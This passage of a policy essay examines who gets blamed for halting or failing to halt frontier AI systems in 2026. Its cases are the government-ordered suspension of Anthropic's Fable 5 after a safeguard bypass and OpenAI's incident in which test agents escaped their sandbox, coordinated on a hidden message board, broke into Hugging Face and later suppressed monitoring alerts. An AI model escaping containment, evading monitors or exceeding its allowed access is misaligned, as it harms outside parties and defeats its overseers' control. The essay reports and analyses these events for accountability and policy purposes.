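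Jassy may not have wanted a shutdown. He told Bessent that he was worried about the cyber capabilities of every developer's frontier models, not only Anthropic's. Amazon could presumably have stopped selling Fable 5 through its cloud, but then its customers would have held it responsible. Passing the finding to the government left the decision to officials, much as player A left the unfair split to player B in the Zurich game. Amazon still got some of the blame, and one of its engineers told Fortune that colleagues were joking that the company had "snitched".

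Officials said that Anthropic had made the decisive choice. David Sacks, a venture capitalist who advises the White House on AI, wrote over the weekend that the administration had asked Amodei to fix the bypass or withdraw the model. He said that Amodei refused and that the government then reluctantly imposed the controls. Senior officials told Politico that the order was a last resort, and Bessent reportedly told Amodei during one call that he was making a bad decision. Sacks added that it was up to Anthropic to act next. On this account, the company could have avoided the order and could end it whenever it liked.

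According to Herrera and Nolan, the Washington Post reported that the National Security Agency was pushing for emergency export controls even before Fable 5 launched. The administration had approved a list of 111 organisations that could use an earlier version of Mythos, and Anthropic later told officials that it had added about 50 more. One was a South Korean telecommunications company that the administration suspected of links to China. A source close to Anthropic said that Anthropic quickly cut off a global telecommunications firm when the government asked. Some news accounts identified the South Korean company as SK Telecom, which said there was no basis for linking it with China. If the Post is right, some officials wanted controls before Amazon's finding was known, and Jassy's warning may have strengthened their case.

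Anthropic refused to withdraw Fable 5 when officials asked but disabled it within five hours of receiving the order. It apologised to customers and told them that the government had left it no choice. *US Govt Orders Anthropic To Suspend Foreign Access To Fable 5* points out that Anthropic had shortly before called publicly for a global framework under which governments could pause dangerous AI systems. A company can consistently want governments to have that power and object to a particular use of it. Still, Anthropic's support for pauses in principle did not lead it to halt its own product over a finding it considered minor.

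The Commerce Department and Anthropic were both responsible for the shutdown of service to American citizens. The department could say that it had restricted only foreign nationals, and Anthropic that it had no other way to comply. The government's excuse is weaker because, by Anthropic's account, officials had demanded that afternoon that the company take both models down entirely.

Amazon Web Services, Google Cloud and Microsoft Foundry, which also sold access to Fable 5, lost the model too. Anthropic later announced that all three companies were helping it draft a common scale for judging how serious a bypass is. The scale would account for how much the bypass adds to what an attacker could do with existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easily someone could turn it into an attack, and how hard it is to discover. With such a scale, a developer and an official would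 at least have a shared way to argue about whether a finding justifies a halt.

### What the shutdown cost

Anthropic said it had deployed Fable 5 to "hundreds of millions of people". Since the model had been out for only three days, this is probably the number of people who could use it rather than the number who had. The company's other models, including the older Claude Opus 4.8, remained available throughout the suspension, so most customers could switch to one of those.

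Businesses could not always switch models immediately. Greenberg Traurig advised clients to find every internal tool, automated agent and customer system that might send data to the suspended models, which could include software that had moved to the newest Claude model automatically. Clients also had to work out which foreign employees and contractors could reach the models, and check that any replacement met their own policies and their promises to customers.

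The clearest example of a harmed customer is Legion LegalTech, a company in San Jose, California, that makes software for lawyers. Stanciuc (2026), in *Legion LegalTech sues US over Anthropic Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shutdown*, reports that Legion built its platform on Anthropic's models and that its development team included Canadians working from Canada. In its complaint, Legion called the harm "immediate, irreparable, and existential". It also argued that "competitive ground lost during a suspension cannot be regained after the fact" (quoted in Thubron's *A legal tech startup is suing the US government for cutting off*). Legion was asking a court for urgent help, so it had every reason to describe its losses in the strongest terms.

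Foreign-born staff at Anthropic lost access to models they needed for their work, which affected many people at the company, according to Axios. A shutdown for the public alone would not have affected them.

Some individual subscribers who had upgraded to try Fable 5 wanted their money back. VTC News' *Người dùng Claude Fable 5 chật vật đòi tiền từ Anthropic*, a Vietnamese report based largely on users' posts, says Anthropic emailed customers offering partial refunds in proportion to the time lost. Only people who had bought or upgraded a plan between 9 and 14 June qualified. Some American users said they had received nothing, while customers in the European Union had more success because EU law gives them 14 days to cancel a digital service. Users' posts cannot show how many people got refunds or how much Anthropic paid.

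The possible loss to investors was far larger. A recent funding round had valued Anthropic at $965 billion, and the company had filed to go public. Herrera and Nolan called the controls an existential threat to Anthropic while its rivals were competing aggressively. Bloomberg suggested, according to Investor.bg, that the restriction could slow the company's growth before the offering. Both assessments date from the first week, when nobody knew how long the controls would last. After the controls ended, NDTV Profit described the shutdown as commercially costly but gave no figure.

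Other critics, including venture capitalists and technology executives, warned that the suspension gave Chinese developers time to catch up with American companies, according to IBTimes UK. In the first week, they could not know that the controls would end after eighteen days, which is little time to lose a lead.

### Whom people blamed, and how fast

On the night of the shutdown, Anthropic blamed the government, telling customers that it disagreed with the order and thought the order rested on a misunderstanding. By the next day, Axios had published an article whose headline named both Amazon and the White House. In the article, a source familiar with the government's thinking accused Anthropic of a "lack of seriousness" and said the company could have prevented the order by fixing the problem or pausing access.

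By Sunday 14 June, foreign politicians had also responded to the suspension. Édouard Philippe, a former French prime minister, said that when others control infrastructure, they can unplug it. Bruno Retailleau, a candidate for the French presidency, called the shutdown a "wake-up call". In Britain, the MP Al Carns said that hospitals, companies and researchers had been using Fable 5, and he saw the suspension as part of a wider loss of technological leadership. Tom Tugendhat, a former security minister, criticised Britain for putting AI safety ahead of building capable AI. In Nolan's account, all four were concerned with dependence on American technology rather than with whether the model was safe.

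American commentators were more critical of the order itself. Dean Ball, an AI policy expert who briefly served in the Trump administration, called it "simply cartoonish" and said he could not tell whether it was an attack on Anthropic through the law or extreme concern for national security. Ben Murphy of the Institute for Progress, a think tank that promotes innovation, warned that developers might become less open with the government about their models. Danny Jenkins, who runs the security company ThreatLocker, told Herrera and Nolan that holding back technology would leave the United States behind and that criminals would ignore export rules.

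Legion filed its lawsuit on 23 June, 11 days after the order. It sued the government but not Anthropic, the company that had cut off its access. Legion argued that the order exceeded the government's powers under the Export Control Reform Act, according to MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US to undo Fable 5, Mythos 5* (2026). It dropped the case once access returned, as its lawyers record in Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360*, so the case did not settle whether the order was lawful.

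These reactions support one part of the premise about blame for a halt. The harm was visible at once, and within a day the people affected had someone to accuse. But the blame was spread among several people and institutions. Lutnick had signed the letter, yet the headlines in Fortune and Axios during the first week named Trump, the White House, Amazon and its chief executive, while officials blamed Amodei. When so many people take part in a halt, the official who signs the order may bear a smaller share of the blame than the premise assumes.

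### The dispute over the evidence

The government argued that a partner trusted by both sides had found a real gap in the safeguards of a uniquely dangerous model, and that Anthropic would not close the gap or withdraw the model. An administration official told Axios that other companies' models did not pose the same threat because none had reached Mythos's level. A gap in a stronger model's safeguards could matter more than the same gap in a weaker one, even if what someone first obtained through it was harmless. Officials had about a day to judge the extent of this gap.

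Government officials may have had another reason to hurry. According to Nolan, Semafor reported that the government suspected a group linked to China had already used the bypass. Semafor could not establish what evidence the suspicion was based on. An Anthropic spokesperson said the White House had never raised Chinese access to Mythos with the company.

Anthropic argued that the finding was narrow. Amazon's researchers had got Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. Anthropic later tested other models and reported that many less capable ones could identify the same vulnerabilities, and that every model it tested, including one from its rival OpenAI, could produce the demonstration. Anthropic also said that the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a testing body inside the Commerce Department, had examined both the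 old and the new safeguards and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong.

Katie Moussouris, who runs Luta Security, read Amazon's report and told Axios that the government's response seemed far out of proportion to it. She is a security specialist from outside Anthropic, but Anthropic gave her the report, so nearly all the published evidence about the bypass reached the public through the company. That evidence favours Anthropic's view of how serious the bypass was, but the government has not published a technical case against it. Anthropic said that Lutnick's letter gave no specific details of the concern and that officials had offered only verbal evidence.

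Anthropic also objected to how the government had acted. It accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe models, but said it should do so through a statutory process with clear rules and technical evidence. It argued that if one narrow bypass were enough to recall a model, no developer could release anything new, because every safeguard in the industry has some weakness. Charlie Bullock, a research fellow at the legal research institute LawAI, thought the order was on "very shaky legal ground". He told Herrera and Nolan that the export powers Lutnick relied on were never designed for AI systems that the public uses over the internet.

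Both sides can cite the new classifier. Anthropic blocked the reported method within 18 days, so asking it for a fix was reasonable. But a 90-minute deadline was too short to train and test one, so withdrawal was the only way to comply in time. The fix also does not show that the halt was justified, since Anthropic maintains that the behaviour the classifier now blocks was never dangerous.

### Why officials acted this time

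Fear of being blamed for a halt does not always stop officials from ordering one. In this case, they halted a frontier model about a day after Jassy's call, on evidence its developer disputed, and kept it offline through more than two weeks of criticism.

Jassy's warning probably made inaction riskier for Bessent. If Bessent had done nothing and hackers had then used Fable 5 to attack American banks, Congress would have asked what he knew, and Jassy, Amazon's chief executive, could have said that he warned Bessent on 11 June. In the expected-blame model, a direct warning to an official raises that official's share of the blame for a catastrophe. At least five other companies had also called officials, so several witnesses could have contradicted anyone who claimed not to have known.

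This pressure depended on the kind of harm officials feared. After a cyberattack on the financial system, legislators, journalists and customers would survive to ask who had ignored the warning. The case gives no evidence about how officials would respond to a danger that might leave no survivors.

The order also carried relatively little political risk for the government because it fell on one company. Rival developers kept their models, and most customers could still use other versions of Claude. An order halting every frontier model would turn the whole industry and its users against the official who signed it, and would leave those users without a substitute.

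Anthropic was already on bad terms with the administration. In October 2025, Sacks had accused it of using fear to win regulation that suited it. Earlier in 2026, the company had refused to let the Defense Department use its models for all lawful purposes without exception, because it wanted to rule out autonomous weapons and domestic mass surveillance. The administration then told federal agencies to stop using Claude and labelled Anthropic a supply chain risk, which Anthropic challenged in court. Sacks denied that this dispute influenced the order. But an official has less to lose by angering a company his colleagues already dislike, and might hesitate longer before acting against one with allies in the White House.

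The government also restrained OpenAI, a company with which it was on better terms. OpenAI delayed the full public launch of GPT-5.6 at the government's request and gave access only to a small group of vetted partners, according to CNA's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable, Mythos AI models*. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, had sat beside Trump at the G7 summit in France five days after the order against Anthropic's models. Altman said that he did not object to extensive safety testing but disliked the idea of the government choosing his customers. This suggests that hostility to Anthropic does not fully explain the government's actions, although a request to delay a launch is much milder than an order to withdraw a product.

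People will also forgive an official more readily for taking a product away for 18 days than for taking it away permanently, especially if the official can present its return as a success. When the controls ended, Lutnick wrote that his department had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve" Fable 5 and to strengthen American leadership in AI. An official who halted a model permanently could not make such an announcement.

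Lutnick's word "approve" also reflects how the episode changed the government's role. The administration had said it would not license AI models, but the day after the shutdown an official told Axios that any model at Mythos's level or above would need to go through the government before release. One person familiar with the matter called this a licensing regime in practice. If that arrangement lasts, an official who is worried about a new model can withhold approval instead of taking the model away from people who already use it. Omission bias should then reduce the blame for caution.

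## The OpenAI breach of July 2026 and the developers' pauses

In July 2026, a month after the government's order against Fable 5, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets for other developers. Officials had issued the order because they feared damage. After the breach, which had already done damage, the developers themselves decided what to stop and for how long.

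### The missed chances to stop the agents

The agents were taking a cybersecurity test, and OpenAI had meant to keep them off the internet. They escaped the test environment and searched Hugging Face's systems for the answers. California later alleged that about 700 agents took part over roughly two and a half days, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026). Hugging Face said the agents had accessed five customer datasets but had not affected any other models or datasets that its customers use. It disclosed the intrusion on 16 July. OpenAI traced it to its own agents on 20 July and announced this the next day.

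An internal team at OpenAI had noticed weeks earlier, in late May, that an agent was reaching the internet without permission and using an improvised message board, the company wrote in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). On 5 July, after heavy agent activity knocked out an internal service, OpenAI opened a security investigation. Its staff closed the gaps they found, and testing resumed. The leaders of that response did not know about the message board or understand how much the agents were communicating. By 8 July the agents had found new ways to reach the internet and each other. OpenAI's monitoring alerted staff on 19 July, several days after the break-in at Hugging Face had ended.

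This is the problem of many hands inside a single company. One team had seen the behaviour, while other people decided how to respond in July. The team could say that the decision was not theirs, and the people who made it could say that they lacked the information. An overseer like the one Thompson proposed, with a duty to find and correct dangerous arrangements, might have connected the two groups.

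OpenAI's own choices also made the agents more likely to misbehave. It ran the test with weaker safeguards than its public products have, and the test's 898 tasks included 198 that none of its models had ever solved. Those 198 made up 93% of the tasks the agents discussed on their message board during the incident. OpenAI concluded that the agents rarely gave up, even when a task seemed impossible, and that some tried riskier methods as they worked longer.

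### Whom people blamed

OpenAI called the incident a "warning shot" for itself and for the world, and predicted that many other developers' models would soon be as capable. It admitted that it had failed, but identified the leaders of the July response only by their role. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) was blunter, reporting that OpenAI had missed several warning signs and failed to act on them.

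Two independent research groups, METR and Redwood Research, published a 91-page analysis on the same day as OpenAI's report. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI had asked them to examine only the events of 7 to 13 July. That week included the break-in but not the warning in May, the start of the security investigation on 5 July or the alert on 19 July. The reviewers could therefore explain in detail what the agents did, but they had much less opportunity to judge the people who might have stopped them. The commission on the attacks of 11 September had itself chosen not to assign individual blame, whereas here OpenAI, the company under review, set the limits.

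Hugging Face, the victim of the breach, was gentler towards OpenAI than almost anyone else. Its chief executive, Clem Delangue, said he was grateful for OpenAI's collaboration and that no single company working in secret would solve AI safety. Common Dreams, an American progressive news site, also quoted David Krueger, who founded an advocacy group against the AI race. He refused to praise OpenAI for its openness and said he would celebrate "when they stop putting my life at risk".

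Other critics objected to talk of AI "going rogue". Heidy Khlaaf, chief scientist at the AI Now Institute, argued that this confuses autonomy with a badly designed reward for a task the developer had set. Klonick (2026), in *The AI That Hacked Its Way Out*, argued that self-serving hype about the breach was steering regulators towards the wrong fixes. If the public blames an AI system, the people who chose the task, the safeguards and when to resume testing may escape attention.

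American officials mostly avoided that mistake. In early August, 15 state attorneys general wrote to OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, telling the company to preserve its evidence and accusing it of "unprecedented and alarming misconduct" (MLex, *US state AGs tell OpenAI to preserve materials*, 2026). In September, Senator Josh Hawley, a Republican, gave OpenAI until 1 October to answer 16 questions. He said it was reckless of the company to continue testing after detecting the behaviour (Stanciuc, *A Republican senator is now investigating OpenAI over the Hugging Face incident*, 2026). Democrats sent questions too, so the criticism was bipartisan (ABC News, *Senators from both parties question OpenAI on breach of AI startup*, 2026).

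Scott Bessent, the treasury secretary who had handled Amazon's warning about Fable 5, was asked about the breach on CNBC on 21 September. Blaze Media's *Bessent blames Sam Altman for OpenAI's rogue tech* (2026) reports that he replied "that it is humans who are responsible, not the AI", and blamed OpenAI's management. He agreed that companies whose agents break out should face legal consequences, and he refused to let the government shield them. Pringle (2026), in *If AI is going to destroy humanity*, quotes him as telling them, "We cannot absolve you of responsibility."

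An official confirmed to Reuters on 30 September that the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices unfair business practices, was also investigating AI developers. But the inquiry covered Anthropic and others as well as OpenAI, and Axios reported that it began before OpenAI disclosed its part in the breach. The inquiry is therefore poor evidence of blame for this incident.

The heaviest response came from California, whose attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI on 16 November for misleading the public and creating a public nuisance, which in law means interfering with rights that a whole community shares. He called the breach "the predictable result of an internal culture at OpenAI" that put growth ahead of safety, according to CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*. Bonta alleged that OpenAI had told investigators about more than 80 occasions when it lost control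 of agents during tests, but had disclosed only 27 publicly. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face* notes that these were not 80 successful attacks. No court has ruled on the claims.

### Other developers with the same problem

OpenAI answered that the lawsuit appeared to single it out for a problem that every major AI developer had identified. This was partly true. On 30 July, nine days after OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic announced that its models had breached three real organisations during badly configured tests going back to April, as Anadolu Agency reported in *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests*. Meta and Google had similar incidents in tests run by the contractor Irregular.

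When a contractor runs the tests, the developer can blame it for failing to isolate the test environment, and the contractor can blame the developer for supplying a model that breaks out of such environments. In the Zurich game, players who handed the decision to someone else escaped most of the punishment. If the public reasons the same way, Meta and Google had less to fear from these incidents than OpenAI did. The parallel is loose, though, because a developer chooses its contractor and can ask how the tests will work before sending a model.

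OpenAI had no such partner. It had trained the model, chosen the test and run it on its own systems, and it had publicly accepted that its agents were responsible. The attorneys general, Hawley, Bessent and Bonta could all name OpenAI. Blame for failing to stop a dangerous system did not spread among organisations here, although the argument's first premise predicts that it would. It spread much more in the Fable 5 case, where people were assigning blame for a halt.

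OpenAI's reply could still work as a defence. If several companies have the same failing, a court or the public may treat it as an industry-wide problem and go easier on each of them. But in the reply OpenAI also admits that the danger was widely known, which makes it harder for any developer to claim surprise at the next incident.

### Whether any individual paid

Blame seems to have fallen mostly on OpenAI as a company. California's lawsuit names the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group PBC as defendants. It also lists 100 unnamed parties whom the state could identify later, according to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures*, so individuals may yet be added. The Florida Attorney General named Altman personally in a separate lawsuit over harm that ChatGPT allegedly did to its users. Prosecutors and regulators can therefore pursue a chief executive,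 but California has so far chosen not to.

The fines California is seeking are small for a company of OpenAI's size. State law allows $2,500 for each violation by each defendant. If a court counted each of 80 incidents as one violation by each of the two companies, the total would be $400,000. A court could count violations differently, for instance by including misleading statements. Bonta also wants OpenAI to surrender any profits from the alleged practices and to change how it works, and either could cost far more.

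OpenAI suspected three of its safety researchers of leaking details of its model designs to an outside researcher and dismissed them on 1 October, The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats* reports. The three, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang, had worked on the investigation of the breach, according to Forlini (2026) in *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*. OpenAI said that they had broken its rules on sensitive information and that it had not fired them "for raising safety concerns or speaking out".

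The researchers dispute this and say OpenAI never told them in writing what they had mishandled, according to Hindustan Times' *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*, which reprints the Wall Street Journal's account. They had been warning colleagues that new model designs could be harder to monitor, and had pushed for more cooperation with outside experts. These accounts don't establish which side is right. But an employee considering asking for a halt, or telling an outside evaluator about a danger, now knows of three colleagues who lost their jobs after contacts of that kind. There is no comparable case of a manager losing a job after letting the July tests resume.

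### What the developers stopped

OpenAI and Anthropic stopped several kinds of work after the breach. Most of it involved reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which a model attempts tasks and a scoring system rewards its successes. OpenAI announced on 18 August that it had paused this training for two weeks on the models it was preparing to release. In *Path to Astra*, it wrote that its largest planned training run had also been on hold until 28 August. On 31 August, Anthropic described its own pauses in *Improving our alignment and security efforts*.

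The widest pause followed a new escape. On 20 September an OpenAI research model in training got limited access to the internet and contacted an outside chatbot. Press Trust of India reported that OpenAI stopped that run, then announced a pause in "all other training, evaluation, and inference with tool-use" for its most capable models. (Inference means running an existing model.) A week later Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that OpenAI had shelved the October release of a new model, GPT-6.1 Astra, because the model had not reliably stayed within its authorised limits in internal tests.

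| Developer | What it stopped | For how long |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Reinforcement learning for models it was preparing to release | Two weeks, as it announced on 18 August |
| OpenAI | Its largest planned training run | Until 28 August |
| OpenAI | Other training, testing and tool use by its most capable models | 11 days, from 20 September to 1 October |
| OpenAI | The public release of GPT-6.1 Astra, due in October | Shelved |
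| Anthropic | Cybersecurity tests of its models by outside parties | Halted by 31 August |
| Anthropic | Its riskier training environments | Several weeks |

In every row, the developer decided to halt without a government order, although state attorneys general were already demanding evidence from OpenAI when it announced the first halt.

These decisions were also much easier to take than the withdrawal of Fable 5. Few people outside a company notice when it pauses training. Delaying a release takes away nothing customers already have, and omission bias makes failing to provide something new easier to forgive. In the model of expected blame, such a pause lowers H, the total blame for a needless halt. If H falls from 10 to 2 and the other invented figures in the first row of the earlier table stay the same, halting brings less expected blame than continuing when the risk is above 1.1%, instead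 of 5.6%.

Fear of blame was probably only one of OpenAI's motives. Its agents had gained control of one of its own research clusters, which is a good reason to stop work even if nobody outside the company finds out. OpenAI also said it was tightening its safeguards partly because of what its forthcoming Astra model could do. The timing fits the idea that a visible accident makes a developer more willing to halt, but it cannot show how much of the change came from fear of blame.

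### What had resumed by December

By December 2026 OpenAI had restarted the training it paused in August and September. The company ended the September pause on 1 October, after 11 days, and resumed reinforcement learning and internal use of its frontier models, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. That decision did not include releasing GPT-6.1 Astra.

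Before resuming training, OpenAI had teams of AI agents look for ways out of its restricted environments. They found several, which the company said it had fixed. It also tightened its limits on internet access. It said the tests had found no easy way for agents to reach the internet while hiding from its monitors. OpenAI announced all this on 23 October, three weeks after training had restarted, so outsiders had no chance to object beforehand.

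METR and Redwood had found other weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems during a trial review earlier in the year. One could have let agents hide hundreds of actions from monitoring. OpenAI said it had since repaired everything that affected its production safeguards, but the reviewers had not verified the repairs, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul*. OpenAI had thus decided when to stop, what counted as fixed and when to start again.

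Bonta cited events after the August pauses against OpenAI. He alleged that the company's systems had detected the escape of 20 September within minutes, but that the run had continued for two hours before people stopped it. He also noted OpenAI's report in early October that agents it was using internally had been able to suppress monitoring alerts, according to Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). A short pause can therefore add to a company's blame if trouble follows, because critics can say that the company knew of the danger and resumed too soon.

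### Promises that depend on rivals

In its safety policy, Anthropic once pledged to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. It dropped that pledge when it rewrote the policy in February 2026. Under the new version, Anthropic would not pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor, according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026).

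Such a condition is understandable in a close race, since a company that stops while an equally capable rival continues may lose customers and influence without making anyone much safer. But if every developer adopted it, hardly any would ever pause, because at most one company can have a significant lead over all the others. When two are level at the front, neither has that lead, and both may carry on however dangerous their models are. A close race is also when companies have most reason to cut corners.

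Anthropic's pauses in August show that it will still stop some work without waiting for rivals. But the pauses were temporary and applied to certain tests and training environments, while the old pledge covered development as a whole.

On 12 September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published the essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He proposed placing outside evaluators inside AI companies, coordinating the pace of development across the industry, and cooperating with other countries. Altman agreed that "we need to pace the frontier", according to ANI's *Sam Altman, Elon Musk endorse Dario Amodei's suggestion to slow pace of AI development* (2026). Anthropic committed to admitting evaluators whatever others did, and Altman pledged that OpenAI would do the same.

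Both companies had begun to act on this by late October. Anthropic announced that METR staff would get "employee-like access" to its systems, though it told employees not to share certain secrets, such as the design of its models. OpenAI reported on its trial review by METR and Redwood, but METR said the company had redacted some of the findings. Evaluators can make a halt more likely, because they may discover a danger and executives who have been warned can less easily plead ignorance. But admitting evaluators does not slow development by itself. Both chief executives endorsed a coordinated slowdown, but neither promised to slow down alone.

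Three days later, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta suggested that the industry did not need to slow down together. ETV Bharat reported that he pointed to Meta's delay of one of its own models over safety and security concerns. His position leaves each company to judge its own products, without commitments from the others.

Bessent responded to the companies' appeals for coordination by saying in the CNBC interview, "They can slow down any time they want to." He accused a developer of admitting to a 10% chance of destroying the world while asking the government to protect it from liability. He called this good business for the company and bad for Americans. In October he again said that AI companies must own their risks (Stan, 2026, *Bessent says AI alarmism without solutions is not leadership*).

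The pauses of August and September prove Bessent right about what one company can do with its own models. His remark also applies to the government, which forced a frontier model offline in about a day in June and is closer than any company to being the lone volunteer in Diekmann's game. But it leaves out the rivals who carry on.

OpenAI had tried to shift the duty to the government. On 9 September it called for mandatory national safety rules, as Reuters reported in *OpenAI pushes for mandatory national AI safety rules*. Binding rules would address a company's fear of being the only one to stop. They would also make officials responsible for deciding when developers must stop, a decision Bessent wanted to leave to the companies.

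On 29 September, President Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House accord, an agreement on internal controls, an outside auditor for each company and a committee of its board. Trump called it "morally binding", but signing was voluntary and nobody can enforce the accord in court, according to NDTV Profit. An auditor may find that a company has ignored a danger, but that company and its rivals each still decide for themselves whether to stop.

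Together, these positions allow each party to wait for another to act. Anthropic's policy makes a pause depend on its lead over competitors, OpenAI wants national rules, and the treasury secretary wants the companies to restrain themselves. Each position is reasonable from its holder's point of view, since a developer cannot stop its rivals and officials can fairly say that the developers know their own models best. But if a catastrophe followed, each party could point to an earlier public statement that someone else should act.

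### When replaceability is a sound argument

Most of these conditional promises rest on replaceability, since each developer expects a rival to carry on if it stops. A developer might accept Thompson's point that this clears nobody of responsibility and still make the factual claim that a halt would be pointless.

Suppose a developer's model has a chance p of causing a catastrophe. If the developer stops, some fraction f of that risk reappears elsewhere, because customers, staff or investors move to a rival. Stopping then reduces the risk by

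p × (1 − f)

If p is 2% and none of the risk moves to rivals (f = 0), a halt removes the full two percentage points. If three quarters of the risk moves (f = 0.75), it removes half a point. If a careless rival creates more risk than the developer removed, f is greater than one and the halt increases the total risk, by one point when f = 1.5. Replaceability is a sound argument against halting when f is close to or above one, but a developer who assumes a high f without evidence is using it as an excuse.

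Having dangerous rivals does not by itself make f high, though people often assume it does. In the earlier example of five equally risky developers, nothing moved to the other four when one stopped, so f was zero and the halt lowered the combined risk. A large remaining risk is a reason to want more developers to stop, but it does not show that the first halt was wasted.

A large remaining risk weakens the reason to halt in one case, extinction, because it can happen only once. Suppose other developers would cause extinction with probability R whatever one company does, and the company would independently cause it with probability p. The company's risk matters only if the others do not cause extinction first, so stopping lowers the total risk by p × (1 − R), assuming none of the company's risk moves to rivals. With p at 2% and R at 90%, that is only 0.2 percentage points. The argument from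 replaceability is therefore most persuasive for catastrophes without survivors, which are also the ones that blame does least to prevent. But R would have to be extremely high, and a developer who sincerely believed it was would have every reason to seek a law or treaty that stopped everyone.

This discount disappears for harms that can happen many times. If OpenAI had halted its tests for good on 5 July, Anthropic, Meta and Google would still have had their incidents, but no rival would have sent OpenAI's agents into Hugging Face, so f was close to zero for that harm. Replaceability can excuse very little of what happens inside a developer's own tests, because a rival's accident adds to the developer's accident rather than replacing it.

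The argument is stronger for dangerous abilities that spread. If one company withholds a model that is good at breaking into computers and another releases a similar model a month later, attackers are delayed by only a month. OpenAI made this kind of argument when it predicted that other models, including some whose weights anyone can download, would soon match its own. A month's delay may still be valuable if software companies use it to fix their products. The value of withholding a model therefore depends largely on how far behind the next developer is and what people do with the time.

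A developer's conduct can help outsiders tell whether its fear of rivals is a real reason for not stopping or an excuse. A developer that wants to stop but fears its rivals should be able to name them and describe how it would verify that they had stopped. "A significant lead" is too vague for this, since the company itself can decide what counts as significant. A promise to pause a specified kind of training once two named competitors had agreed to the same inspection would be much easier to check, and a competitor could accept it.

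Such a developer should also want rules that bind everyone, because they would remove the obstacle it complains of. A company gives up very little by asking for rules in general. Its response to a specific bill that would require it to stop is better evidence of whether it wants them, and the breach had prompted one such bill. A national law would still leave foreign developers free to continue, so a company could honestly support the law at home while warning that f would remain above zero.

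A developer's other precautions also help show whether it is continuing only because of its rivals. If it is, it has no reason to neglect measures that work whatever those rivals do, such as isolating its tests properly and stopping a run as soon as an agent escapes. If Bonta's account of 20 September is correct, OpenAI let a run continue for two hours after its own systems had detected the escape, a delay that competitors' plans could not explain.

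## Laws that say who must be able to shut an AI system down

A law could end this waiting by naming who must halt a dangerous model and when. Lawmakers have mostly proposed a weaker duty to be *able* to halt one, which still leaves someone to decide whether to do so. Politicians and journalists call this ability a kill switch, although shutting down a frontier model takes a set of procedures across many machines.

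### SB 1047 and the duty to be able to stop

In August 2024 the California legislature passed SB 1047, a bill on AI models that cost more than $100 million to train. A later committee analysis lists the ability to shut a model down among the bill's requirements (California Assembly, 2025). The bill required a developer, before training began, to be able to promptly carry out a "full shutdown", stopping the training and every copy of the model under its control. The developer also had to write a safety protocol describing when it would do so.

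Developers would therefore have chosen their own conditions for halting. But if a company had ignored one of those conditions and a disaster had followed, the state's attorney general could have used the company's protocol against it. In the model of expected blame, that raises the developer's share of the blame for a missed halt.

SB 1047 also required developers to consider the risk that a shutdown could disrupt critical infrastructure. This was sensible, because a power company or hospital might depend on the model. But the bill did not specify how much disruption would justify leaving a dangerous model running, so an executive reluctant to halt it could have cited this clause as a reason to wait.

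OpenAI, Meta, Google and Hugging Face publicly criticised SB 1047, according to *California Needs AI Law to Protect from 'Irreversible Harms'* (Jackson, 2025). Critics said it threatened innovation and that some of its requirements were technically infeasible. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September 2024. His reasons, which the California Assembly quotes, mostly concerned which models the bill covered. He argued that a law aimed only at the largest and most expensive models could give the public a false sense of security, since smaller ones might be just as dangerous. He also objected that the bill ignored whether a system was used in risky settings.

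Newsom then asked a group of experts for advice. Jackson points out that their 2025 report did not mention a kill switch. The state based its next AI safety law, SB 53, on that report. Newsom returned to the idea in September 2026, after the summer's incidents, when he ordered state agencies to draft new safety rules. *Newsom orders new AI safety rules for state agencies* (Kuang, 2026) describes the order as reviving parts of the bill he had vetoed.

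### What a cloud provider can see and stop

SB 1047 put parallel duties on anyone operating a computing cluster big enough to train a model the bill covered. The operator had to find out who its large customers were and whether they meant to train such a model. It also had to be able to promptly shut down all the machines a customer was using to train or run models. The bill did not specify when the operator should shut a customer down, so an operator that left a dangerous customer's machines running would not have broken the law merely by failing to act.

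A cloud provider knows who is paying, how many chips the customer has reserved and how heavily those chips are used. A customer who uses thousands of chips together for weeks is probably training a large model. But providers do not normally read their customers' data, and contracts or encryption may prevent them from doing so. A provider can therefore often tell that a customer is training a model without knowing what the model can do.

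A cloud provider can learn much more about a model that it sells to its own customers, as Amazon's researchers did with Fable 5, and it can withdraw that one model from sale. Switching off a developer's machines is much cruder, because it might also stop the developer's safety monitoring and the services that other businesses have built on the developer's models.

A provider that does this loses revenue and risks a lawsuit for breach of contract. In January 2021 Amazon stopped hosting Parler, a social network, over posts encouraging violence around the attack on the US Capitol. Parler sued immediately, and a judge refused to make Amazon restore the service, but Amazon had clearly been the one to end it. Parler was a small customer compared with a frontier developer, which may spend billions of dollars and could take its business to a competitor.

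If a model causes a catastrophe, the public will probably blame the developer far more than the provider that rented out the machines. If the provider cuts the developer off without good public evidence, the provider will get most of the blame. A law requiring providers to be able to halt a model doesn't change either expectation, but it does stop them from claiming that they had no means of acting.

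### What the AI Kill Switch Act would require

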